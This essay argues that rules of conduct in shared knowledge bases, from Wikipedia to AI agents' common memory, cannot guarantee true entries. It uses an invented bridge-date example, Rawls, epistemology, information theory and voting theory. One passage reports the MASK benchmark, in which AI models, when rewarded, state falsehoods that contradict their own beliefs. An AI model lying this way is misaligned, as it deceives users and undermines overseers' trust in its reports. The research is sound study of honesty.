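# Why rules about agent conduct cannot guarantee what a shared knowledge base gets right

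## What do rules of conduct check, and what makes an entry right?

A shared knowledge base is a store of claims that several agents, human or AI, write to and others rely on. Examples include Wikipedia, the scientific literature, and the common memory that a team of AI agents keeps between tasks. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such memories, defines the shared kind as lasting state that more than one party can read or write. Sharing matters because a fact that one agent writes down may guide what another agent does. The people who run these stores mostly manage them with rules about behaviour, such as being civil, citing a source, not repeatedly undoing other people's edits, and submitting to review.

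In an invented example, an encyclopedia entry gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened. Five editors discuss the date politely on the entry's talk page, cite three newspapers that give 1932, and agree on it. But all three newspapers copied a misprinted date from the same press notice. The bridge opened in 1933, so the entry is false even though nobody broke a rule.

The bridge's opening in 1933 is the ground truth here, meaning the fact that settles whether the claim is true, whatever anyone says or does about it. An editor with doubts could do a source check, which means reading the cited newspapers to see whether they support the entry. The entry passes because the newspapers also give 1932, but that doesn't show that the date is true. A fact check is a procedure whose result depends on the ground truth, such as a measurement, a test run of a program or the checking of a proof. Nobody can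 measure a past date, but events leave traces. Suppose the bridge's toll ledger survives, and its first takings are from May 1933. Had the bridge opened a year earlier, the ledger would have started a year earlier, whereas the newspapers would have printed 1932 in either case. Consulting the ledger is therefore a fact check, though it can still give the wrong answer if a clerk misdated the entries.

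### Three kinds of conduct rule

A conduct rule is one that a judge can check from what agents did, without knowing whether the claim is true. The judge works from the conduct record, which consists of edits, messages, citations, votes and reviews. A judge could still check a conduct rule if the year 1932 were replaced with the letter X throughout the bridge record, including the entry, the discussion and the newspaper clippings. The judge could still tell whether the editors were polite, whether anyone reverted too often, and whether the clippings give the same year as the entry. "Write only what is true" is a good rule but not a conduct rule, because nobody can tell whether an editor followed it without finding out when the bridge opened.

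Civility rules cover how contributors treat one another. They forbid insults and threats, and a judge can apply them while paying almost no attention to what the argument is about.

Edit protocols set who may change the text, when and how often. Wikipedia's three-revert rule limits how often one editor may undo others' work on a page within a day, though the site's edit warring policy describes this as a convenient limit, not a definition of edit warring. Journals' standard practice of reviewing papers before publication is also an edit protocol. Designers of AI memory have started to borrow these methods. *Memory as Metabolism* (2026) uses Wikipedia's talk pages, revision histories and flagged revisions as a template for how an AI system might settle contested claims in its own memory. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes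 rules for teams of agents on who may add a candidate claim to common memory, what standard of evidence it must meet, and how any disagreement is recorded.

Among rules of conduct, norms for handling evidence come closest to checking whether a claim is true. Under these norms, contributors should cite sources, disclose interests and declare uncertainty. *Beyond Memory* (2026) applies these norms to machines in its template for a wiki that coding agents maintain. The template attaches an author to every action and includes gates meant to catch agents that file projections as measured facts. Such gates are sensible, since a reader can check a log to see whether a number came from a run or a guess, but that check doesn't establish whether the run measured the right thing.

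Some conduct rules require an agent to check facts. "Run the tests before you merge the code" is a conduct rule because a log shows whether the agent ran the tests, but their result depends on the code.

### Accuracy and what people mistake for it

An entry is accurate when it agrees with the ground truth. Honesty, verifiability, consistency and consensus are easy to mistake for accuracy, and the bridge entry has all four.

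Honesty means saying what one believes, while truthfulness means saying what is true. The five editors were honest, because they believed 1932 was correct and wrote it. In work on AI, this distinction goes back to *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Evans points out that a system that believes the Earth is flat can honestly say so. The same system would be speaking the truth dishonestly if it told its users that the Earth is round because they like to hear it.

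*Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) summarises why Evans and colleagues wanted to hold AI systems to truthfulness. A system that need only state its beliefs has an incentive to believe whatever it would profit from saying, and it can still state falsehoods out of negligence. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues prefer a richer idea of honesty, on which an act is honest to the extent that it gives the other party good reason for trust, but they accept that an honest mistake is still a falsehood. They also repeat an old example of a true but misleading answer. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him last night. An encyclopedia could be full of entries like Mary's answer, so readers want more than accuracy from an entry.

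Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned the distinction into a measurement. They collected 1,500 test cases, each built on a proposition whose truth they knew. For each one they asked a model neutral questions to find its belief, B, and separately put it in a situation that rewarded a false statement, recording what it then stated, S. The model lied if S differed from B. It was inaccurate if B differed from the ground truth, T. For the bridge editors S and B are both 1932 and T is 1933, which is perfect honesty and zero accuracy. (An entry's own accuracy is a comparison of S with T, so a false entry can come from a false belief or from a lie.)

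Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Honesty and accuracy are therefore different properties, since accuracy tended to rise with compute while honesty tended to fall. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the tests were designed to tempt them into lying, so the scores are a poor guide to how current systems behave in ordinary work.

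Honesty is also harder to establish than accuracy, because it requires knowing what someone believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty has no working definition when researchers cannot tell what a model believes. Anyone with the toll ledger can check the entry's accuracy against it without knowing what the editors were thinking.

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check that a claim comes from a reliable published source. An editor's own certainty is not enough, so a woman who walked across the bridge on opening day in 1933 could not correct the date on her word alone. The rating instructions in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) define a similar check, in which raters judge whether an answer represents a document accurately and must ignore whether the document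 is correct. According to *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), an AI system that answers from retrieved documents may give a wrong answer with a correct citation because the cited document is itself false, as happened with the bridge entry.

The bridge editors at least had sources that supported their claims, which many citations don't. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models write research reports with citations, then fetched the cited pages and compared them with the claims. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. Onweller and colleagues call this last measure "Fact Check", but it tests only whether the source supports the claim, not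 whether the claim is true.

As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still worked and were relevant. An AI judge scored the claims and failed any whose cited page didn't address the point or was unclear about it, so some of the failed claims are probably true but badly cited.

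If citing were a good stand-in for accuracy, systems that cite more should be right more often. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots and found a rank correlation of 0.31 between how often they cited and how often they were right, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence, because a comparison of only six chatbots would be unlikely to detect any but a very strong relationship. The mismatch is clearer in individual cases. Gemini 3 Pro cited least often but came third in accuracy, at 93.7%, while GPT-5 came second in citing and fifth in accuracy, at 85.0%.

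Consistency means that claims do not contradict one another, or that the same agent gives the same answer each time. Checking for it can reveal an error but cannot rule one out. If the entry on the bridge gives its date as 1932 and the entry on the river gives it as 1933, at least one of them is wrong. If both give 1932, both may still be wrong. A language model can also repeat the same wrong answer, which *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a self-consistent error. The paper tests for this by taking a wrong answer from a model, asking the same question fifteen more times with some randomness in the sampling, and checking whether every reply means the same as the first.

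Consensus is agreement among several agents, and agreement on a false claim is a false consensus. Whether a vote protects against error depends on how the wrong answers are spread. If they scatter over many values, the vote discards them, and if they pile up on one value, the vote confirms it. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures the piling-up as the probability that two wrong answers to the same question, drawn at random, coincide. With n wrong answers in all, of which n_a are the particular wrong answer a, that probability is

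C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)], summed over the different wrong answers a.

Suppose five people get the bridge's date wrong. If they name five different years, C is 0. If three say 1932 and two say 1931, C is (3×2 + 2×1)/(5×4), or 0.4. If all five say 1932, as the editors did, C is 1 and voting does not help.

Althoubi computed this for two sizes of one open model, with step-by-step reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons, for instance from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of 500 mathematics problems. With reasoning, the models made fewer errors, but those errors were more likely to match. The two effects roughly cancelled overall, so voting did not become useless.

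### What kind of procedure is an encyclopedia?

One could still say that the bridge editors did all anyone can ask, and that a date reached this way is the right one for an encyclopedia to print. Whether that holds depends on what sort of procedure an encyclopedia is. The standard terms for describing such procedures come from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) asked when a fair procedure makes its outcome just, and distinguished three cases.

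The first is perfect procedural justice, which Rawls illustrates with dividing a cake. If equal slices are the fair result, the procedure is to have one person cut the cake and take the last slice. The cutter expects the others to leave the smallest slice, and so makes the slices equal. The standard of fairness exists before the cake is cut, and the procedure is sure to meet it if the cutter has a steady hand and wants as much cake as possible. Rawls thought such cases were rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

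In imperfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for the right outcome, but no feasible procedure is sure to meet it. A criminal trial should convict the defendant if and only if the defendant committed the offence. A court can follow the law carefully and conduct the proceedings properly, and still convict an innocent person. Rawls writes that such an injustice "springs from no human fault" but from an unlucky combination of circumstances.

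In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard for judging the outcome. After a series of fair bets, whatever distribution of money results is fair because fair bets produced it. The players must actually have placed the bets; a distribution isn't fair merely because fair bets could have led to it.

*Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, distinguishes pure procedural justice, where the procedure makes the outcome just, from the perfect and imperfect kinds, where the procedure is just because of its outcomes.

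Encyclopedias and journals both use imperfect procedures in Rawls's sense, because an independent standard of correctness exists and no procedure is certain to meet it. The year the bridge opened was settled before any editor wrote about it, and fair discussion could not change it. Likewise, the effect that a paper reports either exists or does not, whatever the referees recommend. In this respect both differ from gambling. They also differ from cutting the cake, where someone who cuts badly sees the uneven slices and gets the smallest. An editor who has the bad luck to rely on a misprint sees three newspapers agree on the wrong date and loses nothing.

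The entry stated when the bridge opened, not what newspapers had reported, and a reader who looks up the date wants to know about the bridge. Wikipedia's own rules suggest a more modest standard, under which an encyclopedia perhaps only undertakes to report what reliable sources have published. By that standard 1932 was correct, and an editor can completely verify that three newspapers give that date by reading them. Even then, the procedure is imperfect. Five editors who discuss the entry politely can still misread a newspaper, because what the sources published is also a fact independent of the discussion.

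Some editorial decisions are purely procedural, or close to it. Nothing outside the discussion determines whether an article should use British or American spelling, or which of two good photographs goes at the top, so a fair discussion is about all that could make one answer right. Editors have these disputes on the same talk pages and under the same rules as disputes about dates, which may be why it is tempting to think a well-run discussion settles both. The proposal for governed agent memory shows how easy it is to confuse the two. It makes human judgment, or an explicit governance process, the "final arbiter" of conflicts between agents. An arbiter can end an argument about when the bridge opened, but the bridge opened in 1933 whatever the arbiter decides.

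It makes sense to ask how often an imperfect procedure gets the right result and which changes would raise that rate. According to Rawls, the theory of trials has the job of examining which rules of evidence best serve the purpose of a trial, given that good rules can yield the right verdict "not always but at least most of the time".

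## Why can no rule about conduct guarantee that an entry is true?

Someone who enforces conduct rules on an encyclopedia is in much the same position as the court in Rawls's example, which sees the evidence and not the crime. Editors may behave in exactly the same way whether their entry is true or false, and a judge who sees only their behaviour then has to reach the same verdict in both cases. In steps, the argument is:

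1. A judge decides from the conduct record alone whether someone observed a conduct rule.
2. For many claims, the same record can arise whether the claim is true or false.
3. In those cases, a verdict that depends only on the record is the same either way.

So an entry can satisfy the rule and still be false. This version of the argument is a reconstruction, but its parts come from philosophers' work on knowledge and from information theory.

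Only the claim about matching records needs much defence, because the rest follows from what a conduct rule is and from the fact that one record can't both pass and fail the same test. The bridge could have opened in 1932, with the press notice giving the right year, or in 1933, with the notice misprinting the year as 1932. Either way, three newspapers print 1932, five editors find them, and the talk page is the same word for word. A judge who passes the entry in the first case must therefore also pass it in the second, where it is false.

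This situation closely resembles what philosophers of science call the problem of induction. In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) define the problem for scientists who repeatedly choose among experiments. Any finite history of choices and results could have occurred in at least two states of the world, and no choice is best in both.

Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge includes a test for the same weakness. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) explains that, on this theory, a belief counts as knowledge only if it is sensitive, meaning that the person would not have reached it by the same method had it been false. A perfect thermometer reads 98 when the temperature is 98 degrees and would read something else if it weren't. A verdict on conduct does not vary with the facts about the bridge in this way. Nozick's test covers only the situations most similar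 to the actual one, whereas a guarantee would have to hold in every possible situation.

The premise holds for many claims, but not all. "Editors have discussed this date" is a claim about the record itself, so the record shows whether it is true. A mathematical proof on a talk page is another exception, because a false statement has no valid proof. But the judge has to check that the proof is valid, which is a fact check.

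Adding conduct rules doesn't remove the problem. Even if a site required six newspapers, a week of discussion and a unanimous vote, its verdict would still depend only on the record. Stricter rules may well let fewer false entries through, since a false claim may be less likely to produce the record they require. But to keep out every false entry, the rules would have to reject every record that a false claim could produce, along with all the true entries that have the same record. For opening dates, that might mean rejecting every entry that relies on newspapers.

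### How much information can a record carry?

The argument shows that a false entry can pass, but not how much a judge can learn from the record. Information theory, the mathematics of signals, supplies an upper limit. Let T be the truth about a claim, E all the evidence that the agents have, and C their conduct as it appears in the record. If the truth affects conduct only through the evidence, then

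I(T;C) ≤ I(T;E).

Here I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The formula, known as the data-processing inequality, means that the record cannot contain more information about the truth than the evidence did, whatever the agents do with that evidence.

The unit of information is the bit. Suppose a reader knows that the bridge opened in either 1932 or 1933 and thinks the two equally likely. The reader has one bit of uncertainty, the same as for a fair coin before it lands. A record that always matched the truth would remove the whole bit, and one that had nothing to do with the truth would remove none of it. For a source that gives the wrong year with probability e, whichever year is right, the amount removed is

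1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

If press notices get the year wrong one time in ten, e is 0.1 and the notice carries 0.53 bits. The newspapers all copied the notice, so reading three of them also yields 0.53 bits. Suppose the editors then misread or mistype the year one time in twenty. There are only two possible years, so two errors cancel out and the entry is wrong when exactly one occurs. The probability of that is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.14, which leaves 0.42 bits in the record. Discussing the same newspapers for longer or more courteously can't raise the figure above 0.53.

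It can, however, keep the figure from falling to 0.42. The two sides of the inequality are equal when the record preserves everything in the evidence that bears on the truth. An editor who quotes the newspapers exactly and links to scans of them comes close, which is a good reason for rules about quoting and citing.

Rules can also send editors to look for more evidence. If a rule leads an editor to the toll ledger, the ledger becomes part of E and the limit rises. The inequality restricts only what agents can extract from the evidence they already have.

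These figures are averages, so they can't replace the argument about matching records. Suppose one bridge in fifty has a dated photograph of its opening ceremony and the rest have no evidence. The average information per bridge is tiny, but where a photograph exists, it may settle the date.

### The new evil demon

Philosophers have studied a far more extreme version of the bridge editors' bad luck. Lehrer and Cohen (1983), in *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, asked readers to imagine that a powerful demon or malevolent scientist had secretly made human perception, memory and reasoning unreliable. Everything would seem to people as it does now, and they would reason as they do now. Lehrer and Cohen concluded that people would be as well justified in their beliefs as if there were no demon, even though their perceptual beliefs would be false.

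Cohen (1984) developed the case further in *Justification and truth*, arguing that someone whose belief fits the available evidence is "not to be held responsible for circumstances beyond his ken" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem*). The demon is "new" because Descartes had already used one to ask whether anybody can know anything about the external world. Lehrer and Cohen's demon raises a difficulty for reliabilism, the theory Alvin Goldman set out in 1979 that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Perception doesn't do that in the demon's world, so reliabilism implies that the victims' beliefs are unjustified, which seems wrong to many philosophers.

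The misprinted press notice misled the five editors much as the demon misleads its victims, but on a smaller scale. The editors reasoned as carefully as they would have with a correct notice. They are better off than the demon's victims in one respect, because the deception is local and an existing toll ledger could expose it.

Internalists hold that justification depends on what is accessible from the thinker's own point of view. Graham's *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* illustrates their position with two women who have identical experiences. Norma is walking in a park, while Vicki is floating in a vat and a computer feeds her the experience of walking in a park. Internalists conclude that Vicki's beliefs are just as justified as Norma's, and two of them, John Pollock and Joseph Cruz, even claim that reliability has nothing to do with justification. By this standard the bridge editors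 were justified in writing 1932. It is reasonable to judge editors by their conduct, because it would be unfair to penalise them for somebody else's misprint.

Some reliabilists deny that Vicki is justified, a reply Ernest Sosa called "heroic". They usually grant that she is rational or blameless. Beddor explains the difference with a driver whose speedometer has just broken. The speed limit is 60 miles per hour, the speedometer reads 59 and the car is doing 61. The driver has broken the limit but has a good excuse. The bridge editors look much like this driver, except that no rule of the encyclopedia forbade what they did. Beddor doubts that an excuse is all Vicki has, because it is hard to name anything better for her to believe. If it seems to her that she is sipping coffee, she presumably shouldn't conclude that she isn't.

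Other reliabilists agree that Vicki is justified and change the conditions under which a process has to be reliable. Goldman suggested in 1986 that it need only be reliable in "normal worlds", meaning worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. Perception is reliable in those worlds, so Vicki is justified. He gave this up two years later, partly because of a counterexample he credited to Cohen. In a world with clairvoyance waves, people could use clairvoyance as accurately as we use sight, and it would be odd to call their beliefs unjustified just because clairvoyance fails in normal worlds.

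Sosa distinguishes two kinds of justification. A belief has the first kind if it comes from abilities that are reliable in the believer's world, and the second if it comes from abilities that are reliable in ours. Vicki's beliefs have only the second kind. Graham objects that, on Sosa's account, the clairvoyants say something true when they call their beliefs justified, and so do we when we say those beliefs are not justified.

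Lehrer and Cohen's own solution fits the bridge case best. A belief is personally justified if it is probable given everything else the person accepts. It is "verifically" justified if it would still be justified after every error was removed from what the person accepts. The editors accepted that the newspapers had the right year, so they were personally justified in writing 1932, but not verifically justified, because removing that error also removes the support for 1932.

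This dispute is about who counts as justified, and neither side thinks Vicki is right about the park. Internalist justification therefore doesn't guarantee truth. Reliabilist justification doesn't either, because most reliabilists don't require a success rate of 100 per cent. Reliability is closer to what an encyclopedia reader wants, but it depends on what the world is like, and a judge can't determine it from a talk page.

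### Do groups do better?

The demon deceives one thinker at a time. A shared knowledge base has many contributors, but they depend on one another, so their number may not protect it from error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes Sanford Goldberg's argument about testimony. A speaker forms a belief in a way that falls just short of justification and passes it on to a listener, who handles the message faultlessly. Goldberg holds that the weakness in the speaker's thinking leaves the listener's belief unjustified too. If he is right, reading the newspapers faultlessly could not have made up for what went wrong at the press office.

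A group can also go wrong without any bad source, by combining its members' opinions. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) starts from a problem that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the contract, and a third accepts only the breach. Majorities find that there was a contract and that there was a breach, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable.

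The same thing can happen to an encyclopedia. Suppose three editors vote on whether the bridge has stone piers (p), whether it has a steel deck (q), and whether it has both (p and q).

| | Stone piers (p) | Steel deck (q) | Both (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each editor is consistent. Ben thinks the deck is iron, so naturally he votes against "both". If the encyclopedia adopts every majority verdict, one page states that the piers are stone, another that the deck is steel, and a third that the bridge doesn't have both. At least one of the three must be false, whatever the bridge is made of. With the misprint, a false entry was merely possible. Here the voting procedure makes one certain, and all three editors have followed it to the letter. (Since they disagree, at least two of them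 hold a false belief too. The vote hasn't spoiled a set of correct opinions.)

This is the discursive dilemma, and List and Pettit proved that it isn't peculiar to majority voting. They considered any method that turns the members' judgments into a collective set, and asked whether it could meet the following conditions:

- Universal domain: the method works for every combination of individually rational judgments.
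- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgments.
- Systematicity: the collective verdict on each claim depends only on members' judgments of that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

No method that meets all of these conditions can always produce a collective set that is complete, consistent and closed under deduction. A set is complete if, for every claim, it includes either the claim or its negation. It is closed under deduction if it includes whatever follows logically from its contents.

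In the three-editor case, "stone piers", "steel deck" and "not both" each have exactly two supporters. By anonymity and systematicity, the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three would be contradictory. If the group rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "both", since it has rejected "not both". But "both" implies "stone piers", which the group has rejected.

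List and Pettit describe several ways to avoid inconsistent entries, all with drawbacks. The group could vote only on the piers and the deck and derive the rest, but here it would have to accept "both" against the majority's opinion. It could also accept a claim only with a large enough majority. For three linked claims, that majority must exceed two thirds, so three editors would have to be unanimous. The encyclopedia would then publish nothing about what the bridge is made of. Or the group could let one person decide, which would make the entries consistent but leave all of that person's mistakes in them.

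These remedies are worth having, especially for a store where editors settle linked claims months apart and on different pages. A judge can also find the contradiction by comparing the pages, without inspecting the bridge, so a conduct rule could require editors to resolve it. But they can resolve it by deleting the true claim and keeping the false ones.

Conduct rules are mostly written for individuals, on the assumption that good individual habits make a good group. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks tested a version of that assumption mathematically. In their model, each scientist repeatedly chooses one of several options, such as which theory of human concepts to test. She sees the results of her own and her neighbours' trials, though chance affects every result. A method for choosing succeeds if her probability of picking a best option approaches one over time. The independence thesis is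 that methods can succeed for a lone inquirer and fail in a group, and the reverse.

A method can succeed for a scientist working alone but fail in a group. Suppose she picks the option with the best results so far, but explores at random in round n with probability 1/nᵏ, where k is the number of experiments she sees for each one she performs. Alone, she sees only her own, so k is 1. The probabilities 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have a sum that grows without limit, so she never stops exploring and eventually finds a best option. In a group of three who share all their results, k is 3. The probabilities 1, 1/8, 1/27 and so on add up to only about 1.2, so on average she explores little more than once in her whole career. If the best theory does badly in its few early trials, all three may abandon it for good. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues remark that exploring less after seeing more evidence isn't unreasonable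 in itself.

In the reverse case, each scientist is stubborn about a favourite theory. She tests it in round n with probability 1/n, and otherwise tests whichever theory has done best so far. A scientist working alone may never try anything except her favourite and can remain stuck with a poor theory. In a connected community where every theory has a supporter, somebody keeps testing the best one, and her results spread from neighbour to neighbour until everyone has learned of it.

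Individual and group success are not completely separate. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also prove that if every member uses a method that would succeed in any network, however badly the neighbours behave, then the group succeeds too. These results all concern the infinitely long run, so we can't use them to estimate how many errors a real encyclopedia contains. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, urge scepticism about real-world explanations in which irrational members make up a rational group. They don't extend this doubt to the claim that sensible individuals can make up an unreliable group, which is the half of the thesis that matters more for conduct rules.

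The scientists in the model also have an advantage over most editors, because each trial gives them a result that depends on the ground truth. The bridge editors got no such result after they published the wrong year. Even with their trial results, some groups of scientists settle on the wrong theory.

### Objections

"Write only what is true" isn't a conduct rule, because a judge can't tell from the record whether anyone observed it, although every entry would be true if everyone did. More technical versions have the same defect. Beddor points out that a sensitive belief is always true, so "write only what you believe sensitively" would also guarantee true entries, but a talk page doesn't show which beliefs are sensitive. A judge of conduct can enforce something like "write only what you have good reason to think true", and the editors who wrote 1932 complied with that rule.

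Another reply is that a rule can require a fact check. This defeats the argument to the extent that the check can tell the two cases apart, because the records then differ. Suppose the rule for opening dates is to consult the toll ledger and post a photograph of its first page. The photograph will usually show the year the bridge opened, whether 1932 or 1933. If clerks misdate one ledger in a hundred, the same formula as before gives 0.92 bits of information about the year from the ledger, against 0.53 from the newspapers. A rule that admitted only entries that passed a check would guarantee their truth if the check never failed and the record faithfully showed its result.

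In such a case, however, the assurance comes from the ledger, and the rule helps by making somebody open it. A rule that only requires editors to state that they have consulted the ledger loses most of the benefit, because an editor who never opened it can write the same thing.

One could also object that it is unfair to demand a guarantee, since nothing guarantees truth, and this objection is largely right. Lehrer and Cohen make this point about justification in general, writing that we are "always subject to error, no matter how well justified we may be". They warn that anyone who insists on a guarantee will have to deny that people know things they clearly do know. The ledger can be wrong too, so it would be unreasonable to reject conduct rules just because false entries sometimes pass them.

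The objection changes the question from whether a well-behaved group can be wrong to how often it is. Matching records are possible for many claims, but they may still be rare. If misprints like the one in the press notice are rare, most opening dates supported by three newspapers are correct.

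## When is good conduct a reliable sign of accuracy?

Even though a good conduct record can't guarantee that an entry is true, it may make the entry more likely to be true. The record then serves as a proxy, meaning something easy to observe that people use as a sign of something hard to observe. Its value depends on how often true and false claims end up with good records. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer in odds:

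odds after seeing a good record = odds before × P(good record if true) / P(good record if false).

Suppose 80% of the opening dates that editors propose are right, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that 90% of the right dates end up with a good record, with sources cited and objections answered, but so do 60% of the wrong ones. A right date is then 1.5 times as likely as a wrong one to have a good record (0.9/0.6), so a good record raises the odds that a date is right to 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86%. Out of every 100 proposed dates, 84 get a good record, and 12 of those are wrong.

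A bad record is stronger evidence here than a good one. Of the right dates, 10% have a bad record, compared with 40% of the wrong ones, so a bad record lowers the odds that a date is right from 4:1 to 1:1.

How much a good record raises the probability that a date is right depends on the ratio of the rates at which right and wrong dates get one, not on how many dates pass. A very strict rule might give good records to 30% of right dates and 2% of wrong ones. The ratio would be 15, and a date that passed would be right 98% of the time, but the encyclopedia would have turned away most of the right dates. If wrong dates get good records as often as right ones do, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80%.

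### What makes the ratio large

The agents must be competent, because reviewers who can't tell a right date from a wrong one will approve both equally often. In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a committee of the US National Research Council credits makers of aircraft software with meticulous attention to detail and realistic assessment of their own staff and code. Approval from reviewers like that is informative. The committee is much less impressed by the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying software security, under which a product can pass evaluation without the evaluators deeply understanding how it works.

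If several agents endorse a claim, their errors should also be independent, meaning that, given whether the claim is true, one agent's error doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose three people each endorse 90% of right dates and 60% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, the three 90-to-60 ratios multiply to about 3.4, and a date that all three endorse is right 93% of the time. If two of them copy the first, the figure stays at 86%, the same as for one endorsement, so the three newspapers that copied one press notice count as one source.

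Goldman (2009), in *Social Epistemology*, describes an arrangement that comes closer to independence. Most forensic laboratories are the only ones serving their courts, and their staff know that prosecutors prefer a match. The economist Roger Koppl and colleagues ran a game that simulated this situation and found that having three laboratories report instead of one cut the error rate by two-thirds. Koppl credits competition, which gives each laboratory a reason not to report falsely. Goldman adds that keeping the laboratories from seeing one another's reports may help, so that they can't collude.

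To be a reliable sign of accuracy, good conduct should also be harder to produce for a false claim than for a true one. Successful replication by outsiders meets this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) recounts how some scientists announced "cold fusion", a nuclear reaction at around room temperature. They were convinced of their results, but attempts to replicate them failed. But politeness is no harder when one is wrong, and a language model can attach plausible citations to a false claim about as easily as to a true one.

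A good record becomes stronger evidence of accuracy as it ages, provided that errors eventually surface. Suppose that each year someone exposes one in five of the wrong dates that still have a good record, while right dates keep theirs. After five years, the share of wrong dates with a good record falls from 60% to about 20%, and a date that still has a good record is right about 95% of the time. Faults in a car's software tend to surface because the car malfunctions. In 2005 Toyota identified a software flaw that made Prius cars stall at high speed, affecting 23,900 vehicles. A wrong year for a bridge in an encyclopedia causes no such malfunction to reveal the error.

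Errors can stay hidden for a long time even in science. Andrew Wakefield claimed in 1998 that the MMR vaccine was linked to autism, and it took 12 years to debunk the claim. The philosopher David Hull argued that scientists have too much to lose by cheating, since their grants and collaborations depend on their reputations. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that risk deters only people who expect to be caught. Goldman mentions a forensic scientist who falsified results for 15 years.

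Silence is evidence only where people are free to object. English libel law used to make newspapers prove any allegation they were sued over, and Goldman argues that this kept true stories out of print. A lack of bad press about a company was then weak evidence that it had done nothing wrong. In 2006 Britain's highest court accepted that a newspaper could defend a responsible story on public-interest grounds, even if it couldn't prove the story true. If editors did become bolder as a result, their silence about a company became better evidence in its favour.

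### When the record becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It describes how a record of good conduct stops being harder to produce for a false claim than for a true one. When the record itself brings no reward, editors with good evidence for a date produce a good record in the ordinary course of their work, and editors with weak evidence often don't bother. Once the record brings publication, promotion or money, people with weak claims learn what the judges look for and supply it.

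In the example of the opening dates, the decay looks like this, with 80% of proposed dates right throughout and 90% of those getting a good record:

| Share of wrong dates with a good record | Share of all dates with a good record | Chance that a date with a good record is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | 86% |
| 75% | 87% | 83% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% |

A manager who watched only the middle column would think the encyclopedia was improving.

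The Common Criteria may have suffered from this. Some government agencies would buy only certified products, so software companies wanted the certificate. According to the National Research Council, a company would typically hire a contractor to write the documents and tests that the standard required. A second team, often from another department of the same contractor, then reviewed the documents and test results. The evaluation of Windows 2000 cost Microsoft many millions of dollars and finished about three years after the product went on sale. For its successor, Windows Server 2003, Microsoft instead analysed likely attacks during development and ran tools that search code for errors. Even before Windows Server 2003 was evaluated under the standard, its rate of critical vulnerabilities was about half that of Windows 2000.

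This is one company's comparison of two of its own products, and a committee member took part in it. The committee also mentions a database product that had passed several evaluations but had more vulnerabilities than a rival that had passed none. Goodhart's law probably isn't the whole explanation, because the standard was a poor proxy for security to begin with. Evaluators examined security features such as access controls, but attackers can get in through any part of a program. The committee compares this to judging a building's security by inspecting its door locks.

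### How many opinions are there in nine votes?

Agreement among many people is perhaps the most persuasive kind of good record, and the mathematical case for it is old. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the first jury theorem in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, it concerns a majority vote between two options, by voters who are competent and independent. If each voter is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, then adding voters (in pairs, to avoid ties) makes the majority more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. For nine voters, the chance is

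Σ C(9,k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 5 to 9,

where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from nine. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority of three is right 78% of the time and the majority of nine about 90%. The theorem works against incompetent voters. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of nine is right about 27% of the time, so a single voter would do better.

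Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that competence and independence are in tension. The bridge editors, for example, became competent to judge the date by reading newspapers, but they read the same ones. If they had avoided common sources, their opinions would have been more independent but worse.

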